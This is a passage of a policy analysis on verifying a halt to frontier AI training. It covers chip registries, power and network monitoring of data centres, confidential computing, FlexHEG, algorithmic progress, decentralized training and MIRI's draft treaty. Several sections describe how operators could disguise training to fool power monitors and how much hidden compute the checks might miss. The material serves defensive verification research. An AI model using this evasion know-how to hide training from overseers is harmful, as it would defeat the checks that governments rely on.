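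The older chips would remain a problem until they wore out. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. A registry starting at the end of 2025 would have left about 20 million H100-equivalents to trace by other means, while one starting at the end of 2026 will leave about 50 million. Most will be easy to find, but if 1 per cent are not, the year's delay will have raised the number of hidden chips from 200,000 to 500,000.

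This gives premise 2 of the objection some support, but only for part of the task of finding chips. After deciding on a halt, officials could still collect asset lists and inspect the big sites, but they couldn't record a resale that nobody reported at the time or easily trace a front company that had closed two years earlier. A registry would have to exist beforehand to be much use against smuggling, but it wouldn't have to restrict what anybody does with a chip. It also wouldn't show an inspector whether the 100,000 chips in a declared building were being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next frontier model.

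## Checking what the chips are being used for

Unless a halt cuts the power to every large cluster, someone has to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work in data centers that are still running. An inspector can't do this by looking at the chips, because an H100 looks the same doing either.

A government could demand full access to its own companies' data centres, but rival governments are unlikely to give each other that access, because a complete record of what the chips did would contain model weights, training methods and customers' conversations. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and it plans for rules that cover even military and intelligence computing. Chip operators would have to prove that they followed the rules without revealing what they were working on.

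### Accounting for the chips' time

In most schemes, an operator declares what its chips did and a verifier checks the declaration, much as in a financial audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the job into four questions. Did the declared work happen? Was it permitted? Did the known data centres do anything else? Are there any undeclared data centres? An inventory of chips addresses the last question, but the other three require a way to check workloads.

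MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, first published in 2024, describes the basic method as compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips do, lets others check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 16.8 million chip-hours available each week. If checks confirm 16.6 million hours of permitted work, the other 200,000 could contribute only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to hidden training at 40 per cent of peak performance. The paper still rates this kind of verification as difficult overall, because many of the checks might fail against an operator determined to cheat.

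The table compares the main ways of checking the register.

| Method | What it can show | What the verifier learns | Existing chips? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | The declared hardware is there, and nobody has altered it | The site's layout and equipment | Yes | Ready to use |
| Power measurement | Whether work looks like training, and roughly how much there was | The pattern of electricity use | Yes | Trials on single chips and in simulation |
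| Network records | Whether the operator has kept a true record of data going in and out | Fingerprints of the data, not the data | Yes | Published design |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work really happened | Whether the results match | Yes | Needs a facility both sides trust |
| Confidential computing | Which program ran, and its result | The result, with a digital signature | Recent ones only | On sale, but with doubtful security |
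| FlexHEG and similar modules | Whether the chips kept to agreed rules | Whatever the rules say to report | Some versions | Proposals |

### Inspectors, cameras and staff

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared use on-site inspectors, and five use tamper-proof cameras. Neither requires much new technology. Data centres already have security cameras, although a verifier would want cameras that reveal tampering, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses at nuclear sites. To protect secrets, the host's staff could accompany the inspectors throughout, as they do in nuclear inspections.

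Inspectors can confirm that a hall contains the declared servers, that nobody has added a cable, and that a rack which should be off is off. They can't see what a running chip is computing, but the people who work there often know. A verifier could interview them or offer them a protected way to report violations. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. It would be hard to keep a forbidden project of that size secret. But nobody knows how reliable such reports would be between rival states, and the number of potential witnesses will fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

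### Measuring electricity

During training, the chips do arithmetic together, pause to exchange results, and begin again, roughly once a second in large runs. Power use falls during each exchange, which creates a regular pattern. Inference lacks this pattern because customers' requests arrive irregularly. Training also regularly updates the model's weights, which has its own distinct effect on the current.

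*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tests how well these signs work on a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

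Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways. They tested their software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three but not from that one. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An additional test raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so an operator who used one would need more chips or more time, and either would make the training easier for other checks to detect.

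A verifier can check for departures from permitted work without anticipating every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU during permitted work and built a monitor that raises an alarm when the current looks different. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of hidden training in the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

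The result is impressive, but it depends on the recording of permitted work. The monitor may raise constant alarms if the recording is incomplete, so the verifier at least knows something is wrong, but with a corrupt recording it can miss training without any sign. Testing the monitor on known training would reveal only some of these faults.

The trial also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far smaller than frontier models. At the same rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once.

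One meter on a building's incoming supply would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter and found that two readings a second were enough. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods without training. Against the most effective disguise tested, a day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of runs. In small experiments, that disguise roughly doubled or more than tripled the compute needed to train a model.

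These figures come from a model of a data centre in which one job takes nine-tenths of the AI computing power, but a real site could have a messier mix of jobs. The method also detects only the rhythm, so other equipment with a similar cycle would set it off, and a permitted training run would look much like a forbidden one. Developers increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. This kind of training could be harder to recognise because much of the computing for it is inference, and neither trial on the H200 included it.

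The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote in 2025 that retrofitted power and bandwidth meters can't attest to what happens inside a computation. The 2026 trials suggest that power readings can at least indicate what kind of computation it is. They are much worse at showing how much there was. In a simple model, the number of operations is

C = (E − E₀) / r,

where E is the electricity used, E₀ is the part that goes on cooling and other overheads, and r is the average energy per operation. The meter gives only E. The energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage, so the same reading is consistent with quite different amounts of work.

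In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers used Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden work a perfect power meter might fail to rule out. Their estimate was at least 41 per cent of the chips' declared capacity, and 116 per cent on the most cautious assumptions. (The figure can exceed 100 because some types of arithmetic run faster than others.) It fell to 5.9 per cent if the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose further restrictions. Power meters are therefore far more useful when the operator also has to keep a record of its work and let somebody check it.

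### Keeping a record and re-running parts of it

An operator could later rewrite the records, and a rival can't be allowed to read them. A hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data, addresses both problems. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. A verifier who holds the hashes can later check that a record is the original without having had a copy of it.

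Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how to do this for everything that enters or leaves a data centre:

1. A device on each outside link calculates a hash of the passing data and sends the verifier only the hash.
2. The operator stores the data.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a private facility.
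4. Computers there repeat the work and report whether it produces the recorded results.

The operator can use a passive splitter in the optical fibre to watch the line that carries the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The design therefore doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues intend it for existing data centres with 100,000 chips or more. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for materials. That doesn't include the private facility or fitting out a real site.

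The devices would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden job out of the building unnoticed, but they would not stop someone from running it. To see the job itself, a verifier would need to record the data passing between the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that the most thorough way to do this would require redesigned networking hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the AI chips.

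A verifier can also check declared training by re-running part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and code it used. The verifier chooses an interval at random, starts from the earlier copy, repeats the training and checks whether the result is close to the later copy. The match may not be exact, because tiny differences in arithmetic can change a model's output. To check inference, the verifier repeats a sample of requests and compares the answers. Both tests can expose a false description of declared work, but they can't detect work that the operator left out of its records, so power meters and chip-hour accounts are still necessary.

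The private facility may be the hardest part to arrange. The Oxford researchers call it a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and secure together. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the operator guards the room around them and controls what comes out, which might be only the word "pass" or "fail". The room might also need shielding against radio signals. MIRI's survey called computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and nothing in the 2026 trials makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to agree on who controls the facility.

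### Confidential computing

Some recent chips can do part of this checking. With confidential computing, a chip keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and signs a statement of which program it ran. A developer could supply a secret model, and a verifier could supply secret test questions. Both would read the program in advance, and the chip would release only the program's result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology.

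The Oxford researchers think this could quickly be in use for an important part of the world's AI compute, since leading chips already have the feature. But a test of one model is much smaller than a frontier training run. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged the technology better suited to checks on single chips until versions for whole clusters were ready. A month earlier, the cloud company Corvex had announced in *Encrypted NVIDIA NVSwitch and NVIDIA NVLink fabric protect data in use* (2026) that it was using confidential computing in production on Nvidia's B200 systems, with encrypted links between the chips. That partly removes the limitation, but a frontier run joins thousands of servers. Few AI users benefit so far. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers Nvidia's version through the interface that customers'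 software uses.

Security is a bigger obstacle. The UN board doubts that confidential computing would withstand every attack a state could mount. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Software updates can fix some flaws, but hardware flaws usually last as long as the chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. A government may reasonably rely on confidential computing to check its own companies but not to check a rival.

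### FlexHEG

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put the checking in a separate module. A small processor next to the AI chip would monitor what the chip does, and a secure enclosure would protect the equipment from tampering. The design would be public so that every party could examine it, and the rules could be changed without new hardware. For example, governments might agree that the module should count the operations in each training run and stop the run at a limit.

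FlexHEG is the most ambitious method because it could enforce a rule as well as report violations. It would also give whoever controlled the rules power over other people's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Some versions of FlexHEG could enclose existing chips, in a sealed server for instance, while others would need changes to the chips or the hardware beside them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about how long it would take to make such hardware good enough for use between states. Optimists expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Given this disagreement, governments would be unwise to make a halt depend on FlexHEG, but the optimists' budget is small compared with the value of finding out whether they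 are right.

### A week at one data centre

Suppose that a halt forbids training and permits inference, and that a company declares a site with 100,000 H100s for answering customers' questions. The verifier installs:

- cameras and seals in the server halls and cable rooms
- a power meter on the incoming supply, with probes on a sample of servers
- a hashing device on every data link to the outside
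- a set of the same chips in a private facility, for re-running work.

During the week, the supply meter covers 2,016 five-minute periods. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 20 of them will look like training even if there was none. Staff compare each flagged period with the company's log and the readings from individual servers. Inspectors check that the servers match the list and that the seals are intact.

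The verifier also picks 3,200 traffic records and asks the company to produce the originals in the private facility. As with the sampling of servers, if one record in a thousand is false, a sample of this size will catch at least one about 96 per cent of the time. The verifier sees the hashes, the power readings and a list of passes and failures, but none of the customers' questions or the model's weights.

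Even if every sample passes and the company can explain every alarm, the verifier can't conclude that no training took place. If the percentages measured on A100s also held for H100s, the tightest version of the power check would still allow about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work in the week. At that rate, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than five years. With a power meter and no re-running, at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be hidden in the week, and reaching the same total would take about 40 weeks.

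It would be fair to conclude that nobody carried out a large training run at this site during the week. That is enough for one data centre under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but if a company has ten such sites, their combined margins could reach the limit in a little over six months. A single site could pass a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in under three weeks.

### What could wait until after a decision

In July 2025 the Oxford researchers judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The trials since then have been encouraging, but they involved single chips or simulations. Nobody has shown that the whole set of checks works in a busy data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

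A government could still do much of the installation after deciding on a halt. Inspectors, interviews and ordinary cameras need little preparation. The Oxford researchers think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, partly because these devices can be made without the most advanced factories. Baker and colleagues add that precise monitoring might need one device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices, but one per rack would be enough if governments accepted larger errors. Operators whose chips already support confidential computing could start using it without replacing the chips.

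Until the equipment arrived, governments could keep the clusters switched off and let each one restart once its checks were working. So for these methods, premise 2 of the objection holds only if governments think nobody would put up with several months without useful AI.

Research is harder to postpone. A frightened government can order 100,000 meters, but it can't quickly find out whether a hostile expert could fool them, because building prototypes and attacking them takes time. A rival also won't accept the meters until its own experts have tried to fool them. But this research doesn't require anyone to install a meter in a commercial data centre or give up a training run, so it involves few of the political problems that the objection predicts.

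New verification features inside the chips need the longest preparation. The Oxford researchers expect that chips with these features would take several years to make up a meaningful part of the world's AI compute, even if governments could agree on a design. Rapid growth in the number of chips would help, but a halt that also stopped chip production would cut off the supply. A government that wanted to use these features during such a halt would have to get them into chips before it began.

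## Keeping a compute limit effective as training gets cheaper and more dispersed

Governments that set a compute limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be trying to restrict what AI can do. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and they are learning to train one model on chips spread over many places. An off switch that works when governments finish it could therefore miss dangerous training a few years later, even if every company obeys the rules.

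### How fast training gets cheaper

The usual historical estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, all on the same few collections of text. In the formula, a model makes fewer errors if it is larger, trains on more text, or was built later, when developers had better methods.

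If a capability takes R₀ FLOP today and the requirement halves every h months, then after t months it takes

R = R₀ / 2^(t/h).

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, a 23-fold fall. The fall is about 6-fold if the halving time is 14 months and about 147-fold if it is 5 months.

Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models on a common scale built from many tests, estimates 6-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the rate at about 3.5-fold, measured by the length of the tasks models can complete. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, now guesses 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval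 of 2 to 50. He also concedes that one of his papers wrongly assumed every developer had equally good methods at any one time.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The answer is 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how he averages the results, and his overall guess is 20-fold. At the other extreme, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a gain of 1.57-fold a year, based on small models trained with public methods and data from 2019 to 2025.

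The table applies each rate for three years to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The last column is calculated for chips running at 40 per cent of peak performance, at which the original 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 29,000 H100s.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | FLOP needed after three years | H100s to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs | 1.57-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 7,500 |
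| Ho and colleagues | Main training run, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 680 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many tests | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 10²³ | 30 |
| Scher | Catching up with existing models | 20-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 |

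The rows range from a data centre that inspectors could find, at the top, to half a server, at the bottom. Three years is a long time to extrapolate such a fast rate, so the bottom row is too uncertain to base a treaty on, but the middle rows can't be ruled out.

### Whether a cap would slow the decline

Catching up is easier than going first. Scher compares two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The later one used about a tenth of the compute and did better. Followers know that the goal is reachable, and they can train on a larger model's answers. But Epoch AI points out that copying a larger model this way doesn't by itself give a developer access to higher capabilities than before. The fastest rates in the table would therefore exaggerate the problem if a halt began before anyone had trained a dangerous model, because there would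 be none to copy. They would be the right rates to worry about if the halt began afterwards.

A cap might also slow the discovery of better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Even after adding other improvements from the literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from two changes that help big training runs much more than small ones: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains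 that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute.

If that is right, a developer confined to small runs would miss most of the benefit of new methods and might not notice the best ones, because they look ordinary until someone tries them at scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But their largest test model had only 29 million parameters, so their account of frontier training extrapolates very far from what they tested.

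Different evidence also gives some support to the claim that progress is slow at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical review revised in February 2026, compares the original GPT-2 of 2019 with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training cost fell from about $43,000 to $73, or 600-fold in seven years. The review attributes about 6-fold of that to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold amounts to 1.9-fold a year, and the review's guess is that better data was the largest part of it.

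Better data is also the main reason to doubt that a cap would stay effective by slowing the progress that weakens it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is tiny by frontier standards, Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold from better models. Researchers could keep improving data under almost any cap. A cap would also give them a new reason to look for methods that suit small runs, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests they might do so under a lasting compute constraint. A cap would probably slow progress at first, then lose some of that effect as researchers adapted.

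### Progress that a training cap misses

Developers can improve a model greatly after its main training run. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Fine-tuning, or retraining a finished model for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original run, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. Aguirre's way of counting would add this compute to the model's total but would rarely prevent the fine-tuning. A company whose model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train could fine-tune it a hundred times before reaching 10²⁷.

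A trained model can also do better by working longer on each question, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the drivers of recent progress. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. A government worried about such gains would have to check inference as well as training. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

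### Training one model in many places

Developers normally train a model in one building because the chips have to keep exchanging updates, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and then send a compressed summary of what changed, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between big companies, which could use these methods to combine several of their own data centres, and volunteers, who could use them to pool their chips over the internet.

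The volunteer runs are still small. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest one up to March 2026, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, at roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. It performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *Agora* (July 2026) described a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute to train as the first model and 19,000 times as much as the second.

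An open training run is easy to notice because it has to advertise for contributors, but it could be hard to stop. In the system that *Agora* describes, nobody owns the whole cluster or holds all of the model's weights, so it would not be obvious who should receive a shutdown order. An open run may depend on one company, though. Lidin and colleagues passed every update through Cloudflare's storage service, so Cloudflare could have cut the run off.

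A company's decentralized run could be far larger. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, that is about 6.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the parts of such a run as gigawatt-scale blocks. Inspectors would have little trouble finding a data centre of that size, so splitting a run this way helps much more with a shortage of electricity than with evading a treaty.

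Secretly linking many modest sites would be more dangerous. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 290 sites with 100 H100s each, even if dispersal wasted no compute, and that many sites would be hard to keep secret. After three years at Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress, 13 such sites could reach the same capability. Better algorithms and better dispersal reinforce each other, so a plan that can cope with one of them may fail when both improve.

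Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, and asking intelligence agencies to search. He would also encourage small customers to rent chips in the cloud instead of buying them. Only this last measure would do much good years before a halt, and it would favour the biggest cloud companies.

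### Lowering the threshold

Officials could lower the limit as training gets cheaper. To keep it within a factor of two of its original strictness, they would have to revise it every 8 months at Ho and colleagues' rate, every 3 or 4 months if training became 10 times cheaper each year, or every 18 months at Patel and Han's rate. They would need the authority to do this without a new law or treaty each time, and the FRONTIER Act would not give it to them.

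Each cut to the limit also brings more sites under inspection. If inspectors watch every cluster that could reach the limit in 100 days, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP covers clusters of 29,000 or more H100s, while a limit of 4.4 × 10²⁴ covers clusters of 1,300 or more. Each cluster may need its own cameras, meters and hashing devices. Eventually no limit would be workable. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every 8 months, in about ten years a single H100 could do the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. If it falls 10-fold a year, that would take about four and a half years.

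Frontier training still needs enormous sites, which would help keep a compute limit effective early in a halt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents and the time to build a gigawatt site at about two years. No one is likely to build another site that large unnoticed. But the compute needed to reach the frozen frontier would keep falling during a halt. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. If the compute needed halves every 8 months, about 6,400 H100s could achieve the same result in the same time after three years.

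### Restricting research

The other way to preserve a limit is to slow the research that undermines it. MIRI's model treaty pairs its training limits with restrictions of this kind, and Barnett and colleagues list four possible measures:

- keeping track of leading researchers
- banning particular lines of work on algorithms
- monitoring researchers' computers and activities
- instructing AI models not to help with such work.

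They give the first and last a high rating for technical readiness and the other two a medium one.

Barnett also suggests regular interviews with researchers, and notes that so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project unnoticed. But researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. Restrictions on people would also matter much less if AI could do the research. The evaluator METR has already estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI is helping.

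Deciding what to ban would be difficult too. If Patel and Han are right, much of the gain at small scale has come from collecting and filtering text, which people would also do to build a harmless medical model. A ban that exempted this work might miss one of the main sources of efficiency, while a broader ban would put ordinary data engineering under supervision. Research limits would probably also meet fiercer opposition than chip tracking, because they would affect what scientists may study and publish, whereas chip tracking affects companies that own expensive equipment.

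Limits on research are a serious drawback of a long halt, but they don't have to be part of the off switch. During the first six months of a halt, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.7 at Ho and colleagues' rate, or 3.2 if it fell by a factor of 10 each year. A government could allow for that by setting the initial limit at a third of what it thought safe, and use the six months to debate research rules. This would mean a stricter limit on permitted training and somewhat wider inspections from the first day. For a halt of several years, the margin would have to be so large that limiting research might seem less harmful.

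### How long an unused switch lasts

A switch can also lose its value before anyone uses it. Let D be the compute that a dangerous model would take today, and H the largest run that somebody could carry out undetected. If efficiency improves by a factor a each year and hidden computing power grows by a factor g, the hidden run becomes dangerous after

T = ln(D/H) / ln(a × g) years.

As a made-up example, suppose D is 10²⁸ FLOP and the largest hidden group has 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

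| Conditions | a | g | Years until the hidden run is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency improves 10-fold a year, hidden chips grow as fast as the world's stock | 10 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Ho and colleagues' rate, hidden chips grow as fast as the world's stock | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues' rate, hidden chips stop growing | 2.8 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Patel and Han's rate, hidden chips stop growing | 1.57 | 1 | 11 |

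A good chip registry, or a moratorium on chip production, would hold down g. Neither directly affects a, so a production moratorium only delays the problem. Limits on research do affect a, and they are most valuable once the hidden stock has stopped growing.

On the same assumptions, though, the companies working openly would match the dangerous model first. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and with efficiency improving at Ho and colleagues' rate, an open developer would match the dangerous model in about 14 months. Until governments use the switch, the progress of known companies at known sites therefore sets the most urgent deadline. After that, the hidden chips determine how long a halt can last. If governments stopped the open developers just in time and kept the hidden stock from growing, the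 margin would last another 2.6 years at Ho and colleagues' rate, or six at Patel and Han's.

Nobody can work out the real deadline this way, because nobody knows D. Barnett argues that there may be no visible point of no return, since developers can't tell what a model will be able to do before they train it, so he recommends acting early. He also thinks states could repair a failure of hardware monitoring, but he considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

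The parts of an unused switch would need renewing at different rates. Officials should probably review the compute threshold every six months, and more often if the faster estimates are right. They would have to retest monitoring equipment whenever a new generation of chips arrived or developers changed their training methods. For instance, a power meter that recognises training by its regular exchanges might work less well if sites exchange results less often. This work requires a permanent technical staff with access to developers' results and some chips of their own, but they wouldn't have to stop anyone's training or supervise anyone's research.

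## Getting other countries to stop and enforcing the agreement

A government's off switch works only on companies within its reach. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so an American halt would stop most frontier training at first. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A longer halt needs an agreement between states, and the US and China would have to settle at least some of it beforehand.

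### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's model treaty of November 2025 has fifteen articles, with commentary on each. The drafters describe the numbers as their best guesses.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training | Members ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and must approve and monitor runs above 10²² |
| Existing models | Members ban further training above 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips | Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored site |
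| Deadlines | 120 days to register these clusters, then an updated register every 90 days |
| Research | Members restrict work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, helps developers train outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips |
| Suspicious sites | The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year |
| Withdrawal | A member gives 12 months' notice, and removes or disables its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

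These limits are very strict. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute to train as the draft would allow, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the limit. The draft would let people keep using those models. The drafters chose a low limit to leave a margin for unexpected capabilities and better algorithms.

The limit on unmonitored clusters follows from the limit on training. Under the drafters' fairly generous assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. The drafters expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

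A developer planning a run between the two thresholds would have to show officials its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could exempt safe activities, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars.

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would run the monitoring and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, the technical body's director could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a member state. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan follows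 that treaty without being a party and admits international inspectors under a separate arrangement.

### What happens to violators and outsiders

A member that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft also lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a state or group that it credibly believes is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. The attacker would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards.

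The draft is weakest on inspections. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Protective Actions, such as sanctions or sabotage, don't require consensus, so a government that was refused an inspection might resort to them sooner than it wanted to. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours, though no country has ever requested one. The draft partly compensates by letting each power gather its own intelligence and by forbidding members to hide their sites from each other's satellites.

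Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, and would face the same threat of Protective Actions. The Montreal Protocol similarly required members to stop importing ozone-depleting substances from non-members.

Even this very demanding agreement lets the halt begin before all the means of enforcing it are in place. The training ban applies at once, but members have 120 days to find and register their clusters. In that time, a cheat with a million H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak could complete about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for eight training runs the size of Grok 4's. Governments could reduce this risk by first finding the largest sites, which the drafters think would take days or weeks, and switching them off until monitoring was ready.

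### Criticisms of the draft

Some critics share MIRI's fears but would rather let AI advance slowly under tight control, and use the strongest systems people can safely contain to help with safety research. They complain that the draft has no exit plan. It restricts much of the research that might make the halt unnecessary, and the longer the halt lasts, the more chances a country has to pull out. In war games some of these critics have run, similar arrangements often broke down.

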